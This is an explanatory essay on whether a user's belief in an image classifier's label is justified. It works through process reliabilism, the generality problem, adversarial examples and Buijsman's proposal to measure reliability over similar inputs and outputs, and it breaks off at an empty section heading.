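# Which inputs count when an image classifier is judged reliable or unreliable

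## What it means to call an image classifier reliable

An image classifier is a computer system that takes an image and returns a label, such as "dog" or "soap". Classifiers label most ordinary photographs correctly but get some slightly altered or unusual ones badly wrong, so whether a classifier is reliable depends on which images count. Engineers face this question when they test a system, and philosophers face it in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, because people now form beliefs based on what classifiers output.

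The philosopher Stefan Buijsman considers a user who cannot see a picture but sees a classifier's output for it, "dog", on a computer screen. She comes to believe that the picture contains a dog. She may have heard that the system did well in tests, but she doesn't know how it works and cannot check the label for herself. Is her belief justified? The system's designer will probably answer that the classifier labelled, say, 95% of its test images correctly. That figure is evidence, but we need to specify what it is evidence of.

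### Where the test score comes from

Grote, Genin and Sullivan (2024), in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe the standard procedure for estimating a classifier's accuracy. Developers collect a large number of images, each paired with its correct label, and assume that these pairs are a random sample from a probability distribution P. P is like a bottomless urn of labelled images, in which some kinds of image are common and others rare. The classifier is a function f from images to labels. Its accuracy is the probability that f(X) = Y for a new image X, with correct label Y, drawn from the urn. Nobody has the whole urn, so developers estimate this probability from the images they have.

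The developers split the collection into a training set and a test set. To produce the classifier, an automatic procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs match the training set's labels well. The developers set the test set aside until the classifier is finished. Then they run the classifier on it and count how many images it labels correctly.

Developers keep test images separate from training images because of overfitting. A flexible enough system can match its training images almost perfectly without learning anything that carries over to new ones. In an extreme case given by Grote and colleagues, a deep neural network (the type of system behind modern image classifiers) trained on white noise will fit that noise very well and then fail on the next sample. A score on the training images therefore overstates how well the classifier will do on new ones. Scoring it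 on the test images avoids this problem, provided the developers didn't use them to choose among candidate classifiers. Strictly speaking, a test set can be used only once, and developers cannot train on the images they hold back for it.

With that discipline in place, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading test score. For a finished classifier and N test images, the probability that the score will differ from the true accuracy by δ or more is at most 2e^(−2Nδ²). With 10,000 images and a margin of two percentage points (δ = 0.02), the bound is 2e^(−8), or about 0.0007. A developer about to run such a test therefore has less than one chance in a thousand of getting a score that is off by two points or more. This guarantee applies before the images are drawn, and an unlucky, unrepresentative sample can still mislead.

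Test accuracy estimates the chance of a correct label on new images from the distribution that supplied the training and test images. If the user's picture comes from a different distribution, the theory guarantees nothing about it, even though the designer's 95% figure may be sound.

### From a score to a justified belief

Why should a success rate have anything to do with justification? The classic answer comes from Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*. Goldman compared ways of forming beliefs that people regard as faulty (wishful thinking, guesswork, hasty generalization) with ways that they regard as sound (perception, memory, good reasoning). The faulty ones produce error a large proportion of the time, while the sound ones mostly produce truth. He proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, and he took reliability to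 be the tendency of a process to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. This view is process reliabilism. In its simplest form it uses a ratio:

reliability = true beliefs the process produces ÷ all beliefs the process produces

Goldman thought the ordinary idea of justification is too vague to settle exactly how high the ratio must be. He was clear that it need not be 100%, so a justified belief can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) says the ratio must be well above one half but gives no exact figure. Goldman also left open whether the ratio describes what a process actually does over the long run or what it would do in merely possible cases. He thought people ordinarily assume that the two are about the same as long as the possible cases are realistic. That assumption is somewhat less safe for image classifiers.

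A ratio needs many cases, and the user has formed only one belief. Goldman handled this by distinguishing process tokens from process types. Her forming this particular belief is a token, and it produces either a truth or a falsehood. A type is a general kind of process, such as believing whatever this classifier outputs, and only a type can produce truths 80% of the time. But any token belongs to many types. Someone who sees a maple tree through the window has used vision, and has also used vision of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and these two types may have different success rates. Philosophers call the difficulty of picking the right type the generality problem. A type defined so narrowly that it has only one instance is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable.

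Even after the type of process is specified, its reliability depends on which cases are counted. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, says reliability is most commonly understood as a high ratio of true to false beliefs "in some relevant domain of situations", and adds that this domain needs defining. The domain is the range of evaluation, the set of cases over which someone calculates reliability. Buijsman asks how to choose this range and, as Grote and colleagues summarize him, answers that the process needs to be reliable only over a local range of cases similar to the actual one.

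Goldman's theory does not apply neatly to the user, because he counted, with some hesitation, only events inside the believer's nervous system as parts of a belief-forming process. The user reads a label and believes it, in the same way every time, so a process type that mentions only those steps would seem to group good classifiers with terrible ones. A later argument by Sanford Goldberg helps here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2010 that when one person takes another's word for something, the justification of the resulting belief depends partly on how reliably the informant's own mind worked. Buijsman's case extends this treatment from human informants to machines. If the extension holds, the user's belief is about as well supported as the classifier's outputs are, over whatever range of inputs turns out to matter. Otherwise, the classifier's error rate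 bears on her justification much less directly.

### One classifier, several ratios

Whether a classifier is judged reliable depends heavily on the range of inputs considered. Suppose someone runs a trained classifier, with no further changes, on 1,000 photographs that resemble its training images and on 200 that show the same kinds of object from odd angles or half hidden.

| Images in the count | Number | Correct labels | Ratio |
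|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs like the training images | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Photographs with odd angles or hidden parts | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Both sets together | 1,200 | 1,000 | 83% |

If justification required a success rate of at least 90%, the classifier would meet that requirement in the first row but not in the other two. The combined rate also depends on how many photographs of each kind are included. With 1,000 odd photographs instead of 200, and the same 25% success rate on them, it would fall to 60%. The user's own picture does not settle which row to use. An ordinary photograph of a dog belongs to both the first set and the combined one, so choosing between 95% and 83% requires a further reason.

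The example also shows that reliability differs from robustness. Grote and colleagues adopt a definition under which a system is robust when its performance stays relatively stable while something specified, such as the source of the images, changes within reasonable limits. The invented classifier is reliable on ordinary photographs but not robust to odd angles. A classifier that got 40% of its labels right on every kind of photograph would be robust to such changes but not reliable on any kind.

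Unlike either of these, justification is a property of a single belief. In the first row, 50 photographs received a wrong label. A user who trusted one of those labels believed something false, but a reliabilist who counts only ordinary photographs and accepts 95% as reliable enough will still call her belief justified. She need not know the figure, since Goldman allowed that people can have justified beliefs without being able to tell that they are justified. Two people can therefore have the same thoughts and experiences but differ in justification, which Beddor says some philosophers find disconcerting. If two users see identical screens, one connected to a good classifier and the other to a bad one, only the first user has a justified belief, although neither could say why.

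In a well-known objection, Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Many people judge that his belief is unjustified, whatever his success rate. A user who had heard nothing about her classifier would be in a similar position. One who has heard that it tested well has at least some reason to trust it, so her case is a fairer test of what the ratio contributes.

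To count as knowledge, a justified belief must also be true, and Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that even a justified true belief can fall short. Many philosophers therefore add a condition to exclude beliefs that are true only by luck. One such condition, safety, requires that the belief not be false in any close case in which the person holds it. The user's belief can be justified without meeting this condition.

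### Images that make classifiers fail

The odd photographs in the table represent two kinds of image that researchers have studied at length. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make the classifier err. The change is often too small for a person to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes this in terms of distance. The distance ‖x − x̃‖ between a real image x and the altered image x̃ is tiny, yet the network labels x correctly and x̃ wrongly.

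Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in December 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that a leading classifier had labelled correctly and changed them by an average of about 0.0065, on a scale from 0 (the darkest a pixel can be) to 1 (the brightest). The pictures looked the same to the eye, but the classifier now gave the label "ostrich" to every example printed in the paper. Many such images also misled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, so the fault was not limited to one system.

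Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will hardly ever hit. In their experiments with handwritten digits, networks still classified about half of the images correctly under random noise heavy enough to make the digits barely readable, but much fainter changes tailored to a particular network made that network misclassify every image. A test set is a random sample, so a classifier can score very well on it even when such pockets surround the images it gets right, which is why ordinary testing had missed them.

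Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts that determine the right label. They compared these classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a facade that improbable inputs expose as fake. Whether that counts against reliability again depends on which inputs are included. Someone who cares only about the photographs that users actually submit could accept all of their findings and still judge reliability by the 95% figure.

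That reply is harder to give for natural adversarial examples, which nobody has altered. These are realistic images that people find easy but classifiers get wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) assembled 7,500 of them in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. In one illustration, classifiers labelled different pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. The researchers downloaded photographs from public websites, threw out those that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got right, and picked clear images from the rest by hand. Other classifiers not used in the selection also failed on these images. One from the same period got about 2% right, against an estimated 90% for people.

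The 2% score does not measure how common difficult photographs are, because Hendrycks and colleagues kept only photographs that a classifier had already got wrong. Their account of the dragonfly pictures gives a rough idea. They downloaded 81,413, of which 8,925, about 11%, remained after filtering, and they chose 80 of those for the collection. The 11% is not an exact failure rate, because labels on public websites are sometimes wrong and some of the photographs will have been unclear even to a person. Still, it suggests that difficult pictures of dragonflies are not rare. ResNet-50 would score 0% on the final 80, because they were chosen from its errors, but far better on the full 81,413.

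To judge whether the user's belief is justified, we need to answer two questions. Which images should count in the reliability ratio for that belief? And if the same classifier would have failed on some adversarial images, how should those failures affect our judgment, given that she may never encounter such an image?

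## Whether every possible input should count

Buijsman's answer is no. His argument has two premises:

1. Over all possible inputs, nearly every image classifier is unreliable.
2. People can still form justified beliefs by trusting some of these classifiers.

If process reliabilism is true, a justified belief must come from a reliable process. So the reliability that matters for the user's belief must cover only some of the possible inputs. Buijsman bases his argument on classifiers because their success rates are easy to measure, but he means the conclusion to hold for every way of forming beliefs. He sees no deep difference between trusting a classifier's label and trusting a person's word or one's own eyes.

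The argument also assumes that "believing whatever this classifier outputs" is a single process that the user applies to every image. Someone who split that process into several narrower ones could say that the one she used was reliable over all of its inputs, and then the conclusion would not follow. Most of the dispute is about this assumption, but the two premises need checking first.

### Why classifiers fail over all possible inputs

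To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in all, and each number usually takes one of 256 values. That allows 256^150,528 images, a figure more than 362,000 digits long. Almost all of them look like static on an untuned television. Classifiers typically have no label for static, so they output a label such as "dog" or "soap", and a user who believed it would be wrong. Buijsman adds that a "don't know" label would help only partly. It is hard to score how confident a classifier should be in a given label, so many nonsense images would still get an ordinary one. Slight changes to ordinary pictures, sometimes to a single pixel, also cause errors.

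He thinks excluding nonsense inputs would not be enough, because classifiers also fail on many realistic images, such as natural adversarial examples and vehicles in odd poses.

Buijsman's remaining reason is that the world may change after a system's training data is collected, so that the patterns it learned no longer hold. Engineers call this concept drift. His examples come from retail and banking. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, demand forecasting systems accurately predicted how much stock a shop would need. Then people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks, and the forecasts became badly wrong. Fraud detection systems also made mistakes because they flagged sudden purchases of garden equipment as suspicious, which had been a good rule until the pandemic changed what honest customers bought. An image classifier trained on photographs of telephones from 1990 would do badly on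 today's telephones for the same reason.

Drift supports the first premise less well than static does. Suppose a fraud system is right 95% of the time for three years and 50% of the time in the fourth, with the same number of cases each year. Over the four years it is right about 84% of the time, which may or may not be too low. Either way, if we judged the system over its whole life, we would have to give the same verdict on someone who relied on it in the second year and someone who relied on it in the fourth. That is a good reason to limit the range of inputs by time.

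If every possible image counts equally, static largely determines a classifier's score, because almost all possible images are static. A device that output "nothing recognizable" for every image would be right almost every time, although it would be useless. A classifier that correctly labelled every photograph ever taken, but had no label for static, would score close to zero. A reliabilist cannot want a measure that ranks the useless device above the excellent classifier, so there is a case for excluding most possible images even before considering the user's justification.

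### Possible images and actual uses

"All possible inputs" could mean every image that someone could feed to the classifier, or only those that people do feed to it. Buijsman says he means the possible inputs in the actual world, and he takes the standard assumption among reliabilists to be that every actual use of a process counts. If only actual uses count, those vast numbers of images of static don't count, because nobody submits them, and neither do most adversarial images unless an attacker is at work. Buijsman thinks that classifiers can be highly reliable over the inputs people actually give them. His first premise is then false of many classifiers, and explaining how their users can have justified beliefs doesn't require a smaller range of inputs.

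It is also unclear how many reliabilists ever counted every possible input. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, used William Alston's definition, which counts a process as reliable when most of the beliefs it would produce are true across many different situations "of the sort we typically encounter", a restriction that already excludes static. More recently, Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, states the central reliabilist idea in terms of "relevantly similar situations", which he says philosophers most often take to be possible situations close to the believer's own. Many reliabilists had therefore limited the range of situations without saying exactly where it ends.

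Counting only actual uses also has problems. Suppose a prankster submits ten million images of static to the classifier. Its success rate over actual uses falls sharply, and a user's belief about a clear picture of a dog loses its justification, although nothing about her, the picture or the classifier has changed. New classifiers are also a problem, because after one use the success rate is either 0% or 100%.

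Mixed use is the most serious problem. Suppose people use a classifier equally often on two kinds of image, and it is right about 98% of one kind and 50% of the other. Its accuracy over all actual uses is 74%, which is too low for a user with the first kind of image and too high for a user with the second. If the first user is justified and the second is not, the range has to be smaller than the set of actual uses. Buijsman's conclusion can therefore still hold under the changed reading, but it then depends on classifiers whose accuracy varies within ordinary use, and no longer on the images of static.

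### Could the user simply be unjustified?

Buijsman thinks it is clearly wrong to accept that classifiers are unreliable over the relevant range and conclude that nobody gets justified beliefs from them. He points out that similar vision systems guide self-driving cars, which do rather well on highways, though less well in atypical situations. He adds that a simple model can predict house prices better than people for the types of house in its training data, but worse than people for other types.

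These facts are about accuracy within a limited range, so they can show that users' beliefs are justified only if that kind of accuracy is what justifies a belief, which is the point in dispute. The second premise therefore has to rest on the ordinary judgment that someone who relies on a well-tested system for the sort of picture it handles well is believing as she should.

Human sight, like an image classifier, is unreliable when judged over every possible input, which includes scenes in fog, in darkness and at great distances. In his survey of reliabilism, Beddor notes that sight would be unreliable in a world where mirages and optical illusions were common. If unreliability over every possible input meant that a classifier's user wasn't justified in believing its outputs, then nearly everything people believe by looking would be unjustified too. A critic would need a reason to hold classifiers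 to a standard that human sight doesn't meet.

A milder critic might say that the user is blameless for trusting the screen but not justified. Some philosophers say the same about a person whose every experience comes from a deceiving demon. Beddor is doubtful, because this argument implies that people who call the victim's beliefs justified are confusing justification with blamelessness, and there may be no independent reason to think that people systematically confuse the two. The argument looks even weaker when applied to the user, because she may well have a true belief from a source that usually gets such pictures right, while the demon's victim believes mostly falsehoods.

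### Describing the process more narrowly

The main objection is that we can count every possible input and still define the process more narrowly. The user's process may be "believing what this classifier outputs for clear, upright photographs taken this year" rather than "believing what this classifier outputs". A process that narrow might be reliable over all its inputs.

This objection faces the generality problem. The example of the maple tree seen through a window comes from Conee and Feldman, who use it to show that the observer's process can be described in very different ways. She is using sight, and she is also identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction. Forming beliefs in the second way is generally hopeless, but it works here because the obstruction is glass.

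Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution and judged the prospects of finding one "worse than bleak". The rule for choosing the type of process must be principled, it must sort beliefs into justified and unjustified in a defensible way, and it must not rely on the idea of justification, as a type like "believing on adequate evidence" would. Without such a rule, they say, appealing to "the relevant type" of process is like explaining a horse race by saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins. Anyone can make that claim true by picking the type after the race. A critic does the same by judging a classifier on clear, upright photographs because those are the ones it gets right.

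Philosophers have since proposed several rules. Buijsman applies the best-known ones to the user and argues that most of them assign her one broad process, which covers every image the classifier might receive.

Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that the relevant type of process is producing a belief with a certain content from certain evidence. The user's evidence is that the classifier outputs "dog". She has the same evidence whether the hidden picture is ordinary, upside down or adversarial, so all of these cases belong to the same type. Taken literally, Comesaña's type is narrower than "believing whatever the classifier outputs", since it covers only cases where the label is "dog". But facts about the picture can't narrow it further unless the user learns them. If someone told her that the picture was adversarial, her evidence would be different, and so would the process.

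Comesaña later revised his account of how evidence supports a belief, for a reason that an example from Beddor illustrates. A trainee doctor sees symptoms that only one disease could cause but has no idea of the connection. The symptoms indicate the disease perfectly, yet they don't seem to support the trainee in believing that the patient has it. Comesaña now explains evidential support with a kind of probability that he does not reduce to success rates. A user who had heard nothing about the classifier's performance would be in much the same position as the trainee. If so, part of a user's justification comes from what she has heard about the tests, and no choice of the range of inputs can supply that part.

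Another approach is to look at how people ordinarily describe the process. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, draws on experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues. People who see a kitchen chair tend to call it a chair, rather than a piece of furniture or a kitchen chair. "Chair" is the broadest of these categories from which a listener can still learn a good deal, such as that the thing has a seat and a back and can be sat on. Olsson expected people to converge on a middle level for processes too, describing someone as seeing a tree rather than as perceiving something or as seeing a tree in bright sunlight. He called for experiments to test this.

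Beddor reports that Martin Jönsson later ran studies in which participants watched clips from the television series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and said how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of the 16 questions, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. In a follow-up, one group judged how reliable the characters' belief-forming processes were and another judged how justified the characters' beliefs were. The two sets of judgments correlated strongly.

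Buijsman expects people to say that the user believes there is a dog in the picture "because the AI says so". That is plausible, though it is his prediction and not one of Jönsson's results. The description may also be too broad for his purposes, since it fits users of excellent classifiers and users of terrible ones equally well. Olsson lists this among the known ways a typing can fail and calls it the no-distinction problem, where a type is so broad that it groups obviously different beliefs together. A smaller range of images would not solve this problem unless it also left out the images that other classifiers receive.

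In 2019, Jack Lyons proposed a rule based on cognitive science, that two beliefs come from the same type of process when the mind runs the same algorithm with the same parameter values. The parameters are psychological variables that systematically affect the processing, such as how much attention a person is paying. Buijsman argues that the user always takes the same steps from label to belief and that the classifier runs the same program on every image, so the rule again gives one broad type.

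Lyons's types are usually much narrower than that suggests. In Beddor's account, the type for Smith's belief about the maple would be something like recognizing natural things by sight, at a certain light level, with an image of a certain size on the retina and attention allocated in a certain way. For the classifier's user, these details would describe how she reads the screen. A tired user and an alert one might use different processes, but each process would still cover every picture the classifier could receive. So Buijsman is right that Lyons's rule does not separate ordinary pictures from odd ones.

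Buijsman's argument is weaker when he includes the classifier's own operation in the process. Light is a parameter of human sight because it affects how the visual system handles a scene. Blur or an unusual viewpoint might likewise affect what happens inside a neural network. Lyons limits parameters to psychological variables, so applying the idea to machines would extend his view, but the extension would give narrower types of process without relying on success rates. Buijsman would need to explain why dim light changes the process in a person but blur doesn't change it in a network.

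### Why statistical typing collapses

James Beebe's rule, from 2004, is the one that most clearly favours narrow processes. Beebe starts with processes that solve the same kind of problem, by the same procedure, in the same cognitive architecture. This still leaves far too many candidates, because one can always add an irrelevant detail such as "on a Wednesday". He removes such details with a statistical test. If A is a type of process and F is some further feature, then F is relevant when

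P(true belief | A and F) ≠ P(true belief | A).

Beebe keeps dividing types until they are homogeneous, meaning that no further feature changes the probability of a true belief. Whether it is Wednesday presumably makes no difference to that probability, so Beebe ignores it. Whether an image is adversarial makes a large difference, and so does whether it resembles the training images. The relevant type is the broadest homogeneous type that contains the belief in question. For a user with an ordinary photograph, that type excludes adversarial and unusual images, as the objection to Buijsman requires.

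The dividing goes too far. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson argued in 2013 that it ends only when every type contains only true beliefs or only false ones. Suppose the user's process yields true beliefs 95% of the time. Let F be any feature that images have exactly when the classifier labels them correctly. Then the probability of a true belief given A and F is 1, which differs from 0.95, so F is relevant and divides the type. The same reasoning applies to any success rate strictly between 0 and 1.

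Banning features that mention truth would not help, because a very long list of the images the classifier gets right would pick out the same cases by their pixels alone. Once the cases are divided this way, every true belief comes from a perfectly reliable process and every false belief from a perfectly unreliable one. "Justified" then means no more than "true", so nobody can have a justified false belief.

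Lyons illustrates the collapse with someone who tries to multiply two positive whole numbers, m and n, by adding them. The answer is right only when m + n = m × n, which can be rewritten as (m − 1)(n − 1) = 1. Both brackets must then equal 1, so m and n must both be 2.

| Multiplications in the count | Number | Right answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1 | one in a trillion |
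| Both numbers from 1 to 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Both numbers from 1 to 10 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Both numbers 1 or 2 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 × 2 only | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Every step down the table changes the probability of a right answer, so every step passes Beebe's test. The last step gives the process "multiply by adding when both numbers are 2", which always gives the right answer. Yet a pupil who adds to get 4 for 2 × 2 seems no more justified than when she adds to get 6 for 3 × 3, and Lyons regards the two answers as equally unjustified.

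The table is just as much of a problem for using a smaller range. Each row could describe either a narrower process or the same process on a smaller set of cases, and shrinking the range to 2 × 2 also gives 100%. Buijsman replies that a range must have some minimum size and that nobody may choose the range by looking at where the process succeeds. A range of similar inputs would include 2 × 3 and 3 × 3 along with 2 × 2, and the adding method is plainly unreliable over that range.

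### The same problem under another name

Is choosing a range just the generality problem again? As far as the arithmetic goes, it is. For a process type A and a range R,

reliability of A over R = true beliefs from A in R ÷ all beliefs from A in R.

We can also define a narrower type, "using A on inputs in R", and count all of its cases. The fraction is the same, so narrowing the process can produce any success rate that shrinking the range can. Conee and Feldman treat the choice of situations as a separate task and say that the generality problem arises however a reliabilist handles that task. They are right, because fixing the situations still leaves the process to be described. But the success rate depends only on the two choices taken together.

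Comesaña and Lyons choose types by facts about the believer, such as her evidence and mental processing. These facts cannot distinguish an ordinary picture from an odd one, because the user's evidence and processing are the same for both. Buijsman instead puts facts about the picture, which do distinguish them, into the range. This lets the hidden picture affect whether the user is justified, while keeping a natural description of what she is doing.

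Lyons's rule also differs formally from a rule based on similarity. It sorts beliefs into groups that never overlap, so if one belief shares its type with a second, and the second with a third, then the first shares its type with the third. Similarity does not always carry over in this way. If someone turned a photograph of a bus upside down in one-degree steps, each picture would closely resemble the one before it, but the last would not closely resemble the first. A range of similar inputs therefore shifts with the actual input, and no fixed sorting into types can reproduce it.

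Neither difference solves the original problem. Buijsman doubts that anyone can find a principled way to include some statistically relevant features in the description of a process and exclude others. But a range of similar inputs requires the same sort of selection, because someone has to say which features make two images similar. The defender of narrow processes could borrow any principled way of doing that, and without one the smaller range is no better off than Beebe's types. Conee and Feldman's conditions apply to ranges as much as to types. Buijsman's argument gives good reason to think that something must exclude many inputs, but much less reason to think that it must be the range rather than the process.

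Statisticians know a closely related difficulty as the reference class problem. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, illustrates it with William Smith, who wants to predict whether he will be alive in 15 years. He is a 40-year-old American man and a heavy smoker, and survival rates differ between these groups, so his prediction depends on which group he uses. Hans Reichenbach advised taking the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Wesley Salmon preferred the broadest homogeneous class, and Beebe later applied Salmon's test of relevance to processes.

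As Buchholz presents Salmon's version, however, the class takes account of the features that are *known* to be relevant. That stops the dividing well short of a list of all the right answers, because nobody has such a list. But a reliabilist who adopted this version would have to accept that whether the user was justified depends on what people had discovered about the classifier. On Goldman's view, it depends on how reliable the process is, whether or not anyone knows.

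Following Reichenbach's advice also makes the estimated success rate less trustworthy, because a narrower class contains fewer test images. By Hoeffding's inequality, a tester needs about 740 images to guarantee at most a 5% chance that the score is off by five percentage points or more. If only 50 of the test images resemble the user's picture, the inequality gives no useful guarantee at that margin. The most relevant success rate may then be one that nobody can estimate well.

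Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes overcome the reference class problem. They can use very many features of each case, which is like placing the case in a very narrow class, and they can learn from very many cases, which makes the statistics reliable. Older methods had to trade one advantage against the other, since a model with many features and few cases tends to overfit. Some deep networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases accurately. Buchholz concludes that in those settings a network's prediction resembles an accurate inference from a narrow class with good statistics.

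If Buchholz is right, the network has a good way of deciding which label to give the user's picture. But the user wants to know how far to trust that label, and to answer that, someone has to count how often the network is right over some set of pictures. The high accuracy that Buchholz cites is also an average over new cases of some kind. His solution helps with the network's predictions, but anyone who assesses the network still has to choose a reference class.

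The generality problem also arises for rivals of reliabilism. An evidentialist, who holds that a belief is justified when the believer's evidence supports it, might say that the user is justified by what she has heard about the tests, whatever the classifier's real success rate. The philosopher Michael Bishop has argued that this does not avoid the problem. Any plausible theory, he says, must allow that a person is sometimes justified because she knows that she reached her belief in a highly reliable way. In each such case, her way of reasoning also belongs to countless other types with different success rates, so the theory must explain why the rate she knows about is the one that counts. Suppose the user has heard that the classifier is right about 95% of photographs and 60% of photographs taken at night, and that her picture was taken at night. Her evidence includes both figures, and she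 has to decide which to rely on. The rule "choose the narrower class" leads back to Reichenbach's difficulty, even though the lower figure seems the obvious choice here.

Bishop's argument implies that abandoning reliabilism would not get rid of the generality problem, but it covers only people who reason from a known success rate, and it offers no solution. Beddor (2026) treats the problem as open, though he thinks work like Lyons's gives reason to find Conee and Feldman too pessimistic.

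In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor also raises a doubt about narrowing the range of situations to fit what the believer has observed. Suppose it is raining in half of the situations similar to yours, and that when you look outside, appearances are right 90% of the time. It looks rainy, so you raise your confidence in rain from 50% to 90%. Beddor scores a confidence of p at 1 − (1 − p)² when it is raining and 1 − p² when it is dry, then averages over the similar situations. Your old confidence scores 0.75. Your new confidence scores only 0.59 because half of those situations are dry, so responding sensibly to the evidence appears to have made you less reliable.

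One could fix this by counting only the situations in which it looks rainy, but Beddor asks whether a reliabilist has any principled reason to do so. He prefers to score the policy of adjusting your confidence to how things look. If it looks rainy half the time, a policy of being 90% confident of rain when it looks rainy and 10% when it doesn't scores 0.91 over all the situations in which you look. For the classifier, this suggests scoring the user's practice of believing whatever label appears. Scoring the belief "there is a dog" by itself would penalize her for every similar picture without a dog, including those the classifier would have labeled differently.

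Beddor also describes an alternative to a sharp cutoff between situations that count and those that don't. Every possible situation counts, but each has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Situations far from the believer's own, or far from normal, get little or no weight. Static could then be included with almost no effect on the reliability score. This approach still needs a way to set the weights, and the choice can greatly change the result. For the classifier that scored 95% on ordinary photographs and 25% on odd ones, giving the odd ones a total weight of 2% yields a reliability of 93.6%, while a weight of 20% yields 81%. If the threshold is 90%, the user's belief is justified under the first weighting but not the second.

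## Setting the range by similar inputs and similar outputs

Buijsman proposes to count a case only if it meets a content condition and an input condition. Suppose a classifier has output "hammer" for a user's picture. Another case meets the content condition if the classifier's output for it is "hammer" or something similar, or if such an output would have been correct. It meets the input condition if its image differs only a little from the user's picture, and in a way that could plausibly occur. To judge the user's belief, we calculate how often the classifier is correct across the cases that meet both conditions. Buijsman also requires that this success not be an accident, but that requirement doesn't affect which cases count.

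The input condition makes a classifier's reliability depend on the picture it is given. For example, a system that classifies people by gender from photographs may do well on white men's faces but badly on black women's. Such a system is reliable for a photograph of a white man and unreliable for one of a black woman, because in each case the range consists mainly of faces similar to the one shown.

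Buijsman also needs the content condition because similar images can show different things. Images that resemble a picture of a hammer on a cluttered workbench may mostly show other tools on workbenches. We would learn little from a success rate over those images about how reliably the classifier recognizes hammers. Buijsman compares this to a young bird that can reliably see whether a parent is nearby but not whether a predator is. To judge how reliable its belief that a parent is nearby is, we should look at cases that involve parents.

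Neither condition depends on whether the classifier is right. Buijsman insists on this because every system is perfectly reliable over the cases it gets right. Adding two numbers, for example, is a perfectly reliable way to multiply them if the only case considered is 2 × 2. *Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025), a paper on how reliabilists should treat counter-evidence, argues for a similar rule, that the truth of a belief must not weigh heavily when we decide which other beliefs resemble it. Otherwise a lucky guess would resemble only other correct guesses, and guessing would look reliable.

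### Counting cases by content

The content condition includes the hammers that the classifier misses, which can change the result substantially. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test images show a hammer. The classifier outputs "hammer" for 60 images, 57 of them correctly, so it misses 43 hammers. It labels every other image correctly.

| Images in the count | Number | Correct outputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
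| All images | 1,000 | 954 | 95.4% |
| Images with the output "hammer" | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Images that show a hammer | 100 | 57 | 57% |
| Images with the output "hammer" or that show one | 103 | 57 | 55% |

Buijsman's content condition selects the last row. Yet a user who has just read "hammer" on the screen might reasonably care more about the 95%. When the classifier misses a hammer, it doesn't lead anyone to believe falsely that there is one. Similarly, if a cautious witness often says she isn't sure, we don't usually distrust her positive identifications for that reason.

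Buijsman counts misses because we want to know whether the process detects hammers. Imagine a classifier that outputs "hammer" only for hammers with red handles. If we counted only the cases with that output, we would leave out similar pictures of hammers with wooden handles, and the classifier would look perfect. That is a good reason to look at misses, but it doesn't show that they should lower the same ratio. The 95% and the 57% describe different abilities, and the 95% is more useful to someone who has a positive output.

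As a formal tool for measuring reliability by content, Buijsman points to a trust score by Wong and colleagues. It uses the confidence C, between 0 and 1, that the classifier attaches to its output:

Q = C^α if the output is correct, and Q = (1 − C)^β if it is wrong.

The exponents α and β set how much confidence raises the score when an output is correct and lowers it when an output is wrong. The score for "hammer" is the average of Q over the cases in which the classifier outputs "hammer", weighted by how often each case occurs. Suppose α = β = 1 and the classifier outputs "hammer" four times, correctly with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 and wrongly with a confidence of 0.6. The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 4 = 0.75. Wong and colleagues found large differences between labels. The models they examined did well on teapots, cats and hammers but badly on screens and printers.

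Those differences support Buijsman's claim that one success rate for all labels can mislead a user. But the score is a poor substitute for a success rate. With α = β = 1, a classifier that is always right with a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.6, which is lower than the 0.8 for one that is always wrong with a confidence of 0.2. Averaging over outputs of "hammer" also leaves out the misses that Buijsman wants to include. Simply counting the correct outputs for each label separately fits his purpose better.

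He also has to say how similar two contents must be. *Reliabilism and Defeat* gives an example that makes this difficult. A logician fills a bag with 100 slips of paper, half with theorems on them and half with mathematical falsehoods. You draw a slip and believe what is on it without checking, and it happens to be a theorem. That belief could never have been false, so counting only that belief would give 100%, even though you were just as likely to draw a falsehood. The paper concludes that beliefs can be similar in the relevant way even when their contents differ.

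Buijsman's word "similar" allows some variation in content, but perhaps not enough. If your slip is about prime numbers and your other slips are about triangles, the beliefs have little content in common and are comparable only because you formed them in the same careless way. The user of an image classifier doesn't face this problem, since a hidden picture labelled "dog" could have shown something else. But Buijsman wants his rule to apply to every way of forming beliefs, and requiring similar content seems to leave out mathematical cases that should count.

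### Calculating the distance between two inputs

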